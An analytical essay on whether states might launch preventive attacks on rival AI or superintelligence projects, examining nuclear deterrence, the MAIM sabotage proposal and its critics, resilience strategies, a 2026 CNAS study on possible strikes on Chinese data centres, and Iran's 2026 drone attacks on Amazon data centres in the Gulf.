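The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 gives some reason for optimism. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own bombs, although some Americans wanted to. But the United States had few bombs at first and may have doubted that an attack would succeed, whereas a government with a superintelligent advisor might be more confident.

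Exercises at RAND give some evidence about how officials might react. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that participants' recommendations to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had to respond. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, but bypassing those procedures would give people less chance to question the government's intelligence about a rival's advisor, which would be weak.

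Burdette and Demelash recommend making attacks less effective by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. Frelinger and Mueller also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. These measures should reduce the danger once the new sites are ready, but a rival that sees them being built may conclude that it has to attack before they are finished.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists two other ways to avert an attack. One is to threaten retaliation, which is less effective at deterring cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination because the victim may not know whom to punish. The other is to reassure the rival, for example through transparency or an agreement to share the technology, so that it has less reason to attack.

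### Could an advisor defeat nuclear deterrence?

For China and the United States, the argument so far depends on whether an advisor could change the likely outcome of a war. Each can already destroy the other's cities. Fearon, whose 1995 paper set out the bargaining puzzle, doubts that AGI or superintelligence will change this. His essay, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, appears in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues.

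Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat its enemy's army to be able to devastate the enemy's population, but a nuclear state can do so without defeating the army first. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very secure against invasion. Fearon argues that even if AGI made a country far richer and gave it far better conventional weapons, it still could not safely invade a nuclear power.

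To escape this situation, a state would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or build a nearly perfect defence against them. In a surprise attack, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% reliable, the chance that all of them would work would be about 37%.

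The defender can also make the problem harder by adding decoys, hiding more weapons, and disconnecting its control systems from outside networks. It can decide what to do by tossing a coin in a closed room, and an advisor could not predict the result. A cyberattack might disable the defender's communications, but probably only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

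A missile shield would have similar problems. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that lost confidence in its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's territory. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

If Fearon is right, the fall from 50% to 10% in the worked example would never happen between two well-armed nuclear powers, and neither would have a good reason to attack preventively. His argument is especially convincing for an advisor, because the advisor could not test its plan and its owner's engineers and soldiers would have to carry out every step. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups obtain biological and chemical weapons, a danger that China and the United States share an interest in reducing.

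Rendall and colleagues are less reassured. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence we can't yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They also cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

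This is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that deterrence would survive. But a government can't plan much around it, and Fearon's point about testing applies even to weapons nobody has thought of yet. If the advisor's owner had never tried such a weapon, it would be risking its cities on the advisor's answer about whether the weapon would work.

But even a safe deterrent may not prevent an attack if leaders don't trust it. Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to calmly plan a nuclear first strike. He is more worried that in a severe crisis each side might fear the other was about to strike. He also expects states whose weapons become more vulnerable to build more of them and change how they control them, which could itself be dangerous.

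### The case for racing as a case for attack

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence usually assume, contrary to Fearon, that whoever gets there first will dominate everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption for the sake of argument. They argue that if China shares the belief that justifies the race, an American project threatens its survival, and China has a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds.

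An attacker would want to avoid an all-out nuclear war but might think it could keep a cyberattack or a conventional strike limited. Katzke and Futerman suggest that having these non-nuclear options could therefore make an attack more likely. They cite a war game in which the players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

Stealing the leader's work is a less violent option than attacking for the state that is behind, but it undermines the point of the race because the leader never gets far ahead. Security good enough to stop spies gives the rival more reason to use force, and putting all the work in one very secure place would also give the rival a single target.

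Katzke and Futerman think a state racing to build superintelligence could avoid a serious risk of war in only three cases. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, so the state would not need to race them. It might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely given the electricity, chips and researchers involved. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be very close, and the leader could not slow down for safety without risking its lead.

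They propose mutual restraint. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game in the first RAND model. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. If racing alone were worth 12, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma instead.

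Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government races despite a serious risk of disaster. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, which it considers equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement could change this decision, but only if it made China much less likely to build one.

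Their main argument is convincing against anyone who is sure that superintelligence will bring decisive military power, but less so against a government that merely thinks this is possible. In the worked example, if war costs 3, a 25% chance that the rival's advisor will work doesn't justify an attack, but it could easily justify a large research budget. A government can therefore have good reason to race but not to go to war, although rising confidence in the rival's project could lead it from racing to war.

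China may also be less convinced than the argument requires. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to build a lead and then use it to negotiate a safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan seems to assume China would not launch a preventive war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence.

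### Cuba and Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a case of a government risking nuclear war, and it shows how large a risk leaders may accept. When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded their removal, although he could not be sure the Soviet Union would back down. Katzke and Futerman (2025) note in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* that Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

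The same danger could arise under Fearon's account of deterrence. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker. A state that believed a rival's advisor would end its independence would care a great deal, and might accept very high risk.

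In the worked example, a full war would cost 6 and leave the fearful state with −1. A limited strike on the advisor would cost it only 0.5. If the fighting went no further, the state would keep an equal share of the benefits and end up with 4.5. If the advisor is certain to work unless attacked, waiting gives the state at most 1. The strike is therefore better than waiting unless the chance of escalation is above about 64%, a threshold higher than Kennedy's worst estimate.

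That figure is so high because submission is nearly as bad as nuclear war in this example. If the state valued nuclear war at −50, it would accept only about a 6% chance of escalation. Much of the disagreement about preventive attack is over how bad submission is compared with nuclear war, and governments may not know how they would weigh the two until they are in a crisis.

The Cuban comparison has another weakness. American spy planes had photographed the missiles, so Kennedy knew what he wanted removed and could later check that it was gone. A government worried about an advisor might only be able to guess what the system could do, and destroying a data centre would not prove that no copy remained. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to run such risks if the other side's leading systems were clearly improving themselves very fast. Without such clear evidence,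 a leader might find it hard to persuade others in government to risk a war over a system that only gives advice.

War could also start over Taiwan. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States already risk fighting over its status. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. The dispute also fits another commitment problem that Powell analyses, in which rivals bargain over something that will affect their future bargaining power. If control of the island's chip factories determined who could train the next advisor, a side that made a concession over Taiwan today would also be weaker in every later negotiation.

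## Deterrence by threatened sabotage: the MAIM proposal

A state that could attack a rival's AI project might get what it wants just by threatening to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes that great powers use such threats to stop each other from seizing a decisive lead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither dared to attack first.

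### How the threat would work

A rival that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the system and endanger every country. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state that sees a rival getting close would sabotage the project rather than wait to see which happens. They expect sabotage to be cheaper and more reliable than trying to win the race. Because the rival can foresee the sabotage, they argue, it has little reason to start.

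MAIM is meant mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that this could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. For example, if automation let the leader do ten years of research in one, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace.

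The sabotage would escalate in steps. States already spy on each other's AI projects, and they could then covertly interfere with a project's training runs or equipment. Open cyberattacks would come next, followed by physical attacks on data centres and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. At each step, the rival would see how serious the matter is and have a chance to stop before the next. Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attacks as a last resort and do not call for governments to carry them out. They think governments will want to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that this would be less dangerous if everyone knew what to expect.

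*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several measures to keep deterrence stable. Governments would discuss which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond, so that a first act of sabotage doesn't look like the start of a war. Companies would build data centres away from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Governments would also inspect each other's data centres and check where advanced chips are, which would help them tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary consumer service.

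MAIM also requires governments not to protect their leading projects too well, because rivals can't deter a project they can't disrupt. Oscar Delaney, who reviewed the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that governments that favour MAIM should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. But a laboratory that foreign spies can get into may be open to criminals too, which could undermine Hendrycks and colleagues' other aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

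### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for why this works. Suppose a first strike costs I and has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. If it succeeds, the attacker gains a prize worth V, and if it fails, the attacker suffers damage D from the retaliation. The attacker breaks even when

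V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success makes sense for any prize worth more than about 12. With only a 10% chance, the prize must be worth more than 910. Each side can therefore discourage an attack by ensuring that enough of its weapons would survive one.

According to the same paper, the loser of a race to AGI cannot make such a threat. If the winner controls its AGI, the loser is too weak to retaliate, and if the winner loses control, the loser suffers the disaster too. MAIM therefore relies on a threat to stop the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, but it is prevention because it is motivated by a future danger.

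In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and doubt that MAIM has any of them. For example, a country under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming, knows who launched them and can be confident of hitting back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because sabotage can stop a project even if nobody finds out who did it, and it doesn't depend on surviving an attack first. They compare such sabotage with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

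Their reply is correct about the act of sabotage, but anonymity would undermine the escalation ladder. A government can't treat sabotage as a warning from Beijing if it thinks the cause was a disgruntled employee or a faulty cooling system. The comparison with Iran also leaves out the main difficulty, the risk of nuclear retaliation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

### Seeing the danger in time

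In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) gives four reasons why China and the United States might misjudge each other's progress. The first is that chips, computing power and data centres are comparatively easy to observe but may be poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, which it had developed much more cheaply than leading American models, partly through better algorithms.

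Progress may also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to interpret, and they would have many places to watch, including at least a dozen laboratories in the United States. The spying itself could provoke a crisis, because an agent who can check on a rival's progress can probably steal the research too. Arnold adds that one or both sides might spread false information to look less advanced than they are.

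Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose there are 20 large projects and one is a bid for superintelligence. If an agency has a 90% chance of flagging the real bid and a 10% chance of flagging each innocent project, it should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false. Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence. But the consequences of missing a real bid could be irreversible, so a frightened government might act on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, might strike first.

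Even with better information, states would still have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers disagreed about whether it was a good idea to set red lines for autonomous research, meaning thresholds that would trigger a strong response. One said that making a line more concrete also makes it a worse guide to the danger. For example, a limit of 1,000 AI agents working on research at once would be clear, but 900 better agents might be more dangerous.

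Hendrycks and Khoja think a large fleet of AIs designing its successors without human help is a clear enough line. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their lines over time through talks, and early acts of sabotage would show a rival that it had crossed one. Hendrycks and Khoja regard poor visibility as a problem with any race to superintelligence, and one that MAIM's inspections would reduce.

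The power grid is not a very good comparison, because a national blackout would be obvious, while a government might be unsure whether the AI research it had threatened to punish had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states would have poor information even without MAIM. But a government that has publicly threatened sabotage may feel it has to act on that information to stay credible, whereas one that has made no threat can more easily wait.

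Climbing the ladder also takes time. Four steps would take nearly half a year if a government needed six weeks to carry out each one and see how the rival reacted. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which could be long enough. *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that a recursion could happen too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. In that case, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections to enforce earlier limits.

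### Whether sabotage could stop a project

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that either country could carry out the threat. Mazarr later explained in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the owner could rebuild destroyed data centres, move the work elsewhere or put it underground.

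Less violent methods may only cause delays. Abecassis notes that developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. He estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, China and the United States routinely sabotage each other's AI projects. This has slowed the projects but never stopped them.

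Fear of retaliation may also discourage sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, under which the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case the United States might ignore their threats of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading AI projects are easy targets now. The projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily, and they depend on supply chains that powerful states could block for months or years. Protecting all this would take so much time and money that a project would fall behind.

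This seems to describe accurately how companies train leading models today, but that may change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and hardware to make huge data centres unnecessary eventually, so they think deterrence can only slow AI down for a while. For example, if the number of chips needed for a given system halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips now would need only about 3,000 in five years. They also warn that if developers became very good at preventing cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only option left. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking war.

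The threat of sabotage could also speed up the race. Mazarr argues that a state which reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks could use it to block the attack. A state that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to move faster and to hide that it is doing so. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would still be useful against such a state. It would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose less alarming methods to avoid the most serious threats. If it protected its project and refused to negotiate, other states would learn that its intentions were hostile and could justify a stronger response.

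That last inference is unreliable, because a state with purely defensive aims would also protect its data centres if others were threatening to attack them. Burdette and Demelash recommend such protection because it makes preventive attack less tempting, but under MAIM a rival could treat it as a reason to escalate.

### Whether losing the project is enough

Abecassis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. The state to be deterred must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line, and the other side must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The threat must be believable, which requires the ability and the will to carry it out. The threatened harm must outweigh what the state could gain by going ahead, and the state must care about such losses and gains. Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's biggest problem, but that the size of the threat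 is also a serious one.

MAIM mainly threatens a state with the loss of its project, which the state would also lose by abandoning it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and an attempt costs 5. If sabotage only makes the attempt fail, the state should still go ahead unless the sabotage has more than a 95% chance of working. If the saboteur also inflicts harm worth 100 whenever it stops the project, the attempt stops being worthwhile once sabotage has about a 48% chance of working. Stronger punishment thus makes up for unreliable sabotage. But Abecassis notes that deterring a state by making it expect to fail is usually more stable than threatening it with wider harm, and attacks on targets unrelated to AI could easily lead to war.

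Very cautious leaders might hold back at lower odds to avoid wasting a huge investment or causing a crisis. But leaders who believed the alternative was permanent subjugation might accept almost any odds. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would try to dominate through superintelligence at all costs if it expected the escalating response they describe.

Abecassis also finds the plan for transparency circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to start with ordinary espionage and gradually add agreed methods of verification. This might work if the early espionage is good enough, which Arnold doubts.

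Abecassis would set limits much earlier, for example on making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these activities more easily, and a state that broke a limit would not immediately reach superintelligence. But such limits would also delay useful AI, so governments would accept them only if they were very worried.

Delaney, in the IAPS review, puts the chance of MAIM happening at about 25%. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China's sabotage would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. These are rough personal estimates, but they show how MAIM could fail even if each step is more likely than not. Delaney adds that the arrangement might not last long enough for anyone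 to develop superintelligence safely, especially without good verification.

### Deterring a superintelligent advisor

MAIM concerns superintelligence in general, so applying it to an advisor is an inference. A threat of sabotage would hardly work once the advisor was finished. A rival could see the data centres used for training and try to disrupt them, but it might never find every copy of a finished advisor that only a few officials used. The owner could also ask the advisor how to prevent sabotage.

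A rival would also struggle to tell how long it had left to act. Abecassis points out that developers can make a system considerably more capable after its main training, by training it further or giving it better software to work with. They can't always predict how much these changes will help. The rival might decide that a half-trained system was harmless and then miss the improvements that made it a superintelligent advisor.

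The red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose might not cover an advisor. Researchers could ask the advisor how to build a better system and then run all the experiments themselves. No fleet of AIs would be doing research on its own, so the project would not have crossed the line, even if the advisor supplied every important idea. Relying on people would slow the work and give rivals more time, but the work would also look much like ordinary research.

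An advisor also gives other countries less reason to fear a loss of control, because people decide what to do with its answers. This fear is half of the case for sabotage, and the half that the owner's allies are most likely to share. If that fear is weak, a state that attacks an advisor project can hardly claim to be protecting everyone, and the owner may find more support for retaliating.

Sabotage might still work on a finished advisor if it made the owner distrust the advice. Delaney notes that China could tamper with American AI systems, or claim to have done so, and make the United States afraid to rely on them. An advisor would be especially vulnerable to such doubt, since its owner gains nothing from answers it is afraid to use. The owner could test a weapon design, but it could not easily test advice on how a foreign leader would react to an ultimatum. A false claim of tampering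 would be easy to make, though, so the owner might reasonably ignore it.

### Resilience instead of sabotage

Mazarr thinks MAIM is designed for a sudden leap that probably won't happen. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach different fields at different times, so that neither side gets a single chance to dominate the other. He also argues that greater intelligence won't bring proportionate gains in strategic decision-making, because too much depends on chance and on how people react. If he is right, a rival has less to fear from a superintelligence's strategic advice, which is the advice its owner would most want. Mazarr is more worried about a growing number of separate dangers, such as terrorists designing a pathogen or AI systems causing harm on their own. Attacking another country's data centres would do little about most of these.

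His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts. China and the United States would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would support this with openness and restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and on accidents and misuse. It would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and wider society harder to disable, for example by dispersing and protecting data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing to operate essential services after an attack.

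Mazarr believes peace in the Cold War depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. He objects that MAIM instead bases stability on a constant threat to strike first. He wants the United States to be able to absorb an attack and respond, so that no rival thinks it could attack without retaliation.

Parts of the plan conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to be open about its intentions but hide parts of its AI industry, while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, both would be better protected but might know less about each other, which could increase their suspicion. He also admits that leaders who believed in a sudden leap might act rashly even if they were wrong. He sees little sign of this belief in either government so far, but thinks that could change if a clear threshold appeared.

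The RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller also put resilience first in "AGI Rideout", their 2026 strategy for getting through the transition to AGI without a disaster, whatever course it takes. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they changed. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. It draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller want to deter conflict without disrupting American AI progress, and to keep as many long-run options as possible open to decision-makers.

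Resilience may be worth paying for even if there is never an attack. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that managed these risks well could gain an advantage over one that only tried to build the most advanced systems. Governments therefore have a reason to fund resilience even if they disagree about how likely superintelligence is.

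Resilience has a large advantage over sabotage as a response to a rival's superintelligent advisor, because a state can prepare without knowing whether the rival has finished the system. It can hide its missile submarines better, replace vulnerable codes and plan for a loss of communications. If the rival then starts building a new weapon, the state may have time to develop a defence. These preparations would help much less in a negotiation if the rival had learned from its advisor the lowest offer the state would accept.

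## A 2026 proposal to prepare strikes on a rival's data centres

The debate over MAIM is mostly about what China might do to stop an American project. *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's study, published by CNAS on 27 August 2026, also considers the opposite case, in which China gets close to AGI first and Washington has to decide whether to stop it. Stokes worked in the White House on then Vice President Joe Biden's national security staff, according to *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024), published by the USCC, a US congressional commission on China. He proposed that the government work out when and how it might intervene, with bombing as one of the options. Several websites misreported this as a call to bomb Chinese data centres.

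Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, without forecasting when it will arrive, and uses the history of US-China rivalry to speculate about what would follow. He is also unsure how hard China is trying to build AGI. It is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI developers the way it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. An American plan to stop China from reaching AGI might therefore target projects with more ordinary aims.

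### The four phases

Stokes divides the approach to AGI into four successive phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. He makes nine recommendations to the US government. Most of them fit one phase better than the others, though matching them to phases takes some inference.

While both countries are still pursuing AGI, they can compete and talk at the same time. Stokes wants the United States to balance near-term and long-term bets on AI and to keep its resources and technology from helping Chinese developers. He also wants diplomatic channels for discussing AGI with China and with allies, and a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems.

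Once one country is very close to AGI, the other has to decide whether to intervene while it still can. For this phase, Stokes recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would explore when and how they might intervene to keep China from developing AGI.

If one country already has AGI, the other can try to undermine it or catch up. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage in which a "laggard state" sabotages the leader's systems by infiltrating its facilities or launching a cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Conventional bombs could also destroy data centres, but he notes that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. He also advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer China's AGI.

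Once both countries had AGI, they would still be rivals and still need to coordinate. Stokes wants the United States to limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy, without unnecessarily restricting their choices. His remaining recommendation, programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, could apply in any phase.

Stokes accepts that the phases may blur together. A government planning a strike on a superintelligent advisor might therefore think its rival was close to finishing the system when the rival had already finished and copied it.

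### What the headlines got wrong

In the headline of *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Collins (2026) attributes that advice to Stokes. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), or "Crazy Proposal", has a similar headline and told German readers that Washington must be ready to destroy the relevant infrastructure if a Chinese breakthrough looks likely. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, repeats the claim but adds that no incident has occurred.

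Stokes recommends an exercise, and the options he wants the government to examine include diplomacy, espionage and cyberattacks as well as military force. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, on the French site Developpez.com, quotes his warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

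But Stokes does think the government should consider strikes if China is about to reach AGI, including preventive strikes before it does. Officials would have to work out which sites to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the strikes against the risk of a general war. A reader in Beijing could reasonably find that alarming even without seeing the headlines.

### What a government would need to know

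Stokes discussed the planning at an online event on 3 September. He wanted the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action, according to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 that cites the South China Morning Post. He compared this to how officials once learned about nuclear weapons and worked out what the science meant for policy.

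The intelligence would have to be very good. Suppose US officials are 80% sure that a Chinese project is close to AGI, 80% sure that they have found every important site, and 80% sure that China could not soon resume the work elsewhere. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 51%. The case that worries Stokes is also one of the hardest to foresee. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the United States leads by some months in frontier models, so he is thinking of a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps drawing on the country's strength in robotics.

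William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, warned that strikes could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He also called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might or might not use them in the future.

An exercise might lead officials to the same conclusion, which is a good reason to hold one. Suppose a Chinese training run has three months left and uses ten equally large sites. If a strike destroys three of them and the other seven can take over the work, the remaining work takes about 4.3 months, so the attacker has risked a war for a delay of less than six weeks. Destroying nine sites would stretch the remaining work to 30 months, unless China rebuilt sooner, but a strike large enough to gain years would be hard for China to distinguish from the start of a general war.

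The result would be different if the run depended on one site that China could not replace. An exercise could help officials find out which situation they were in, but they would first need accurate information about China's data centres.

### The reaction in China

The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) responded on 4 September with *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), which called the idea extremely reckless and accused the study of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure. According to WinFuture, Chinese state media likened such an attack to terrorism.

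The commentary on 华侨网 was slightly more measured. It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but argued that discussing strikes so openly makes the atmosphere more hostile. It also said that competition over technology doesn't justify war, and accused some American politicians and think-tank staff of making threats.

A day later, in 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai AI Research Institute attributed the proposal to growing American impatience in the AI race with China. He thinks Americans have begun to treat AGI like a nuclear weapon that they must contain, whereas he sees it as a foundation for almost all future technology, much like the internet.

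The same report presented Stokes's comparison to nuclear weapons as a remark about the strikes. He had been describing how officials might learn about a new technology, but in the report the comparison appears to show that he regards AGI as a weapon to destroy in advance. Peng's criticism is a fair response to the idea of preventive strikes, but the comparison is weak evidence for that criticism.

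### How planning can confirm a rival's fears

The United States might plan to strike only if it had overwhelming evidence that China was about to gain a decisive advantage. China would see the discussion of targets but would not know how much evidence the United States would require, or whether a future president would require as much.

How much one study should change Beijing's mind depends on how likely Beijing thinks such a study would be if the US government were not preparing to strike. Suppose Beijing sees a 10% chance that the government is seriously preparing to strike. It expects a study like this to appear with 90% probability if the government is preparing, and with 60% probability if it is not, because American think tanks publish on almost everything. The study should then raise Beijing's estimate only to about 14%. But if Beijing thinks former officials rarely write such things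 without encouragement, and so replaces the 60% with 20%, its estimate should rise to about 33%.

China could respond by spreading its AI projects over more sites and hiding some of them, which American officials might take as a sign that it was close to a breakthrough. They might then strike on weaker evidence, which is what China had feared. China could also make similar plans against American data centres, and it currently has a stronger motive to do so because the United States is ahead.

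Keeping American planning secret would avoid some of this, but a leak could look worse than a published study. Openness also has some value if a rival learns from it which actions would be dangerous. A rival would learn little about that from Stokes's proposal, because the exercise would come before the United States has decided what it would refuse to tolerate.

The diplomatic recommendations could reduce the harm, though they received much less attention. Stokes and his CNAS colleague Daniel Remler have separately argued for talks on military AI, in a case summarised in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026). They think Washington and Beijing could agree on measures to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on new military technology. Such talks might make American intentions clearer, but China would have little reason to share details of its data centres with a government that might use them to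 choose targets. Stokes's proposed tracking system has the same difficulty, because it could show that China is far from AGI and the United States need not act, or it could provide the evidence for a strike.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres

Iran had already attacked data centres by the time Stokes's study appeared. In early March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing the country, its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps launched drones at Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) describes this as the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. The drones and the fires that followed damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply.

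Moffet and Travers (2026) report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that two data centres were hit in the Emirates and another was damaged in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Debris from a strike had caused an AWS centre to shut down the day before, according to earlier reports.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified the attacks by claiming that the data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities, according to researchers at Georgia Tech. Ten days after the first attack, an Iranian news agency extended the argument to major technology companies' data centres and other assets across the region, calling them "enemy technology infrastructure".

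Iran may have struck the data centres partly because the United States was reportedly using AI to choose targets. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped American forces identify, locate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. But it is unclear whether the centres Iran hit were involved. The legal analysis site Just Security found no public reports on whether the United States or any other country in the war had used data centres in the Gulf for storage or AI processing. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States or on military premises, so moving it to Amazon's Gulf centres would have needed special authorisation.

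Even if Iran's claim was correct, it was objecting to AI that its enemies were already using in a war. There is no sign that it was trying to stop anyone from building AGI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract more attention from adversaries that want to harm their rivals. That motive fits the Gulf attacks much better than fear of a future superintelligence does.

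### From the Gulf to a nuclear-armed rival

The attacks show that a government at war may treat a company's data centre as a target, and that drones can put one out of action. They may also make such attacks easier for other governments to imagine. They are much weaker evidence about whether strikes could stop an AI project.

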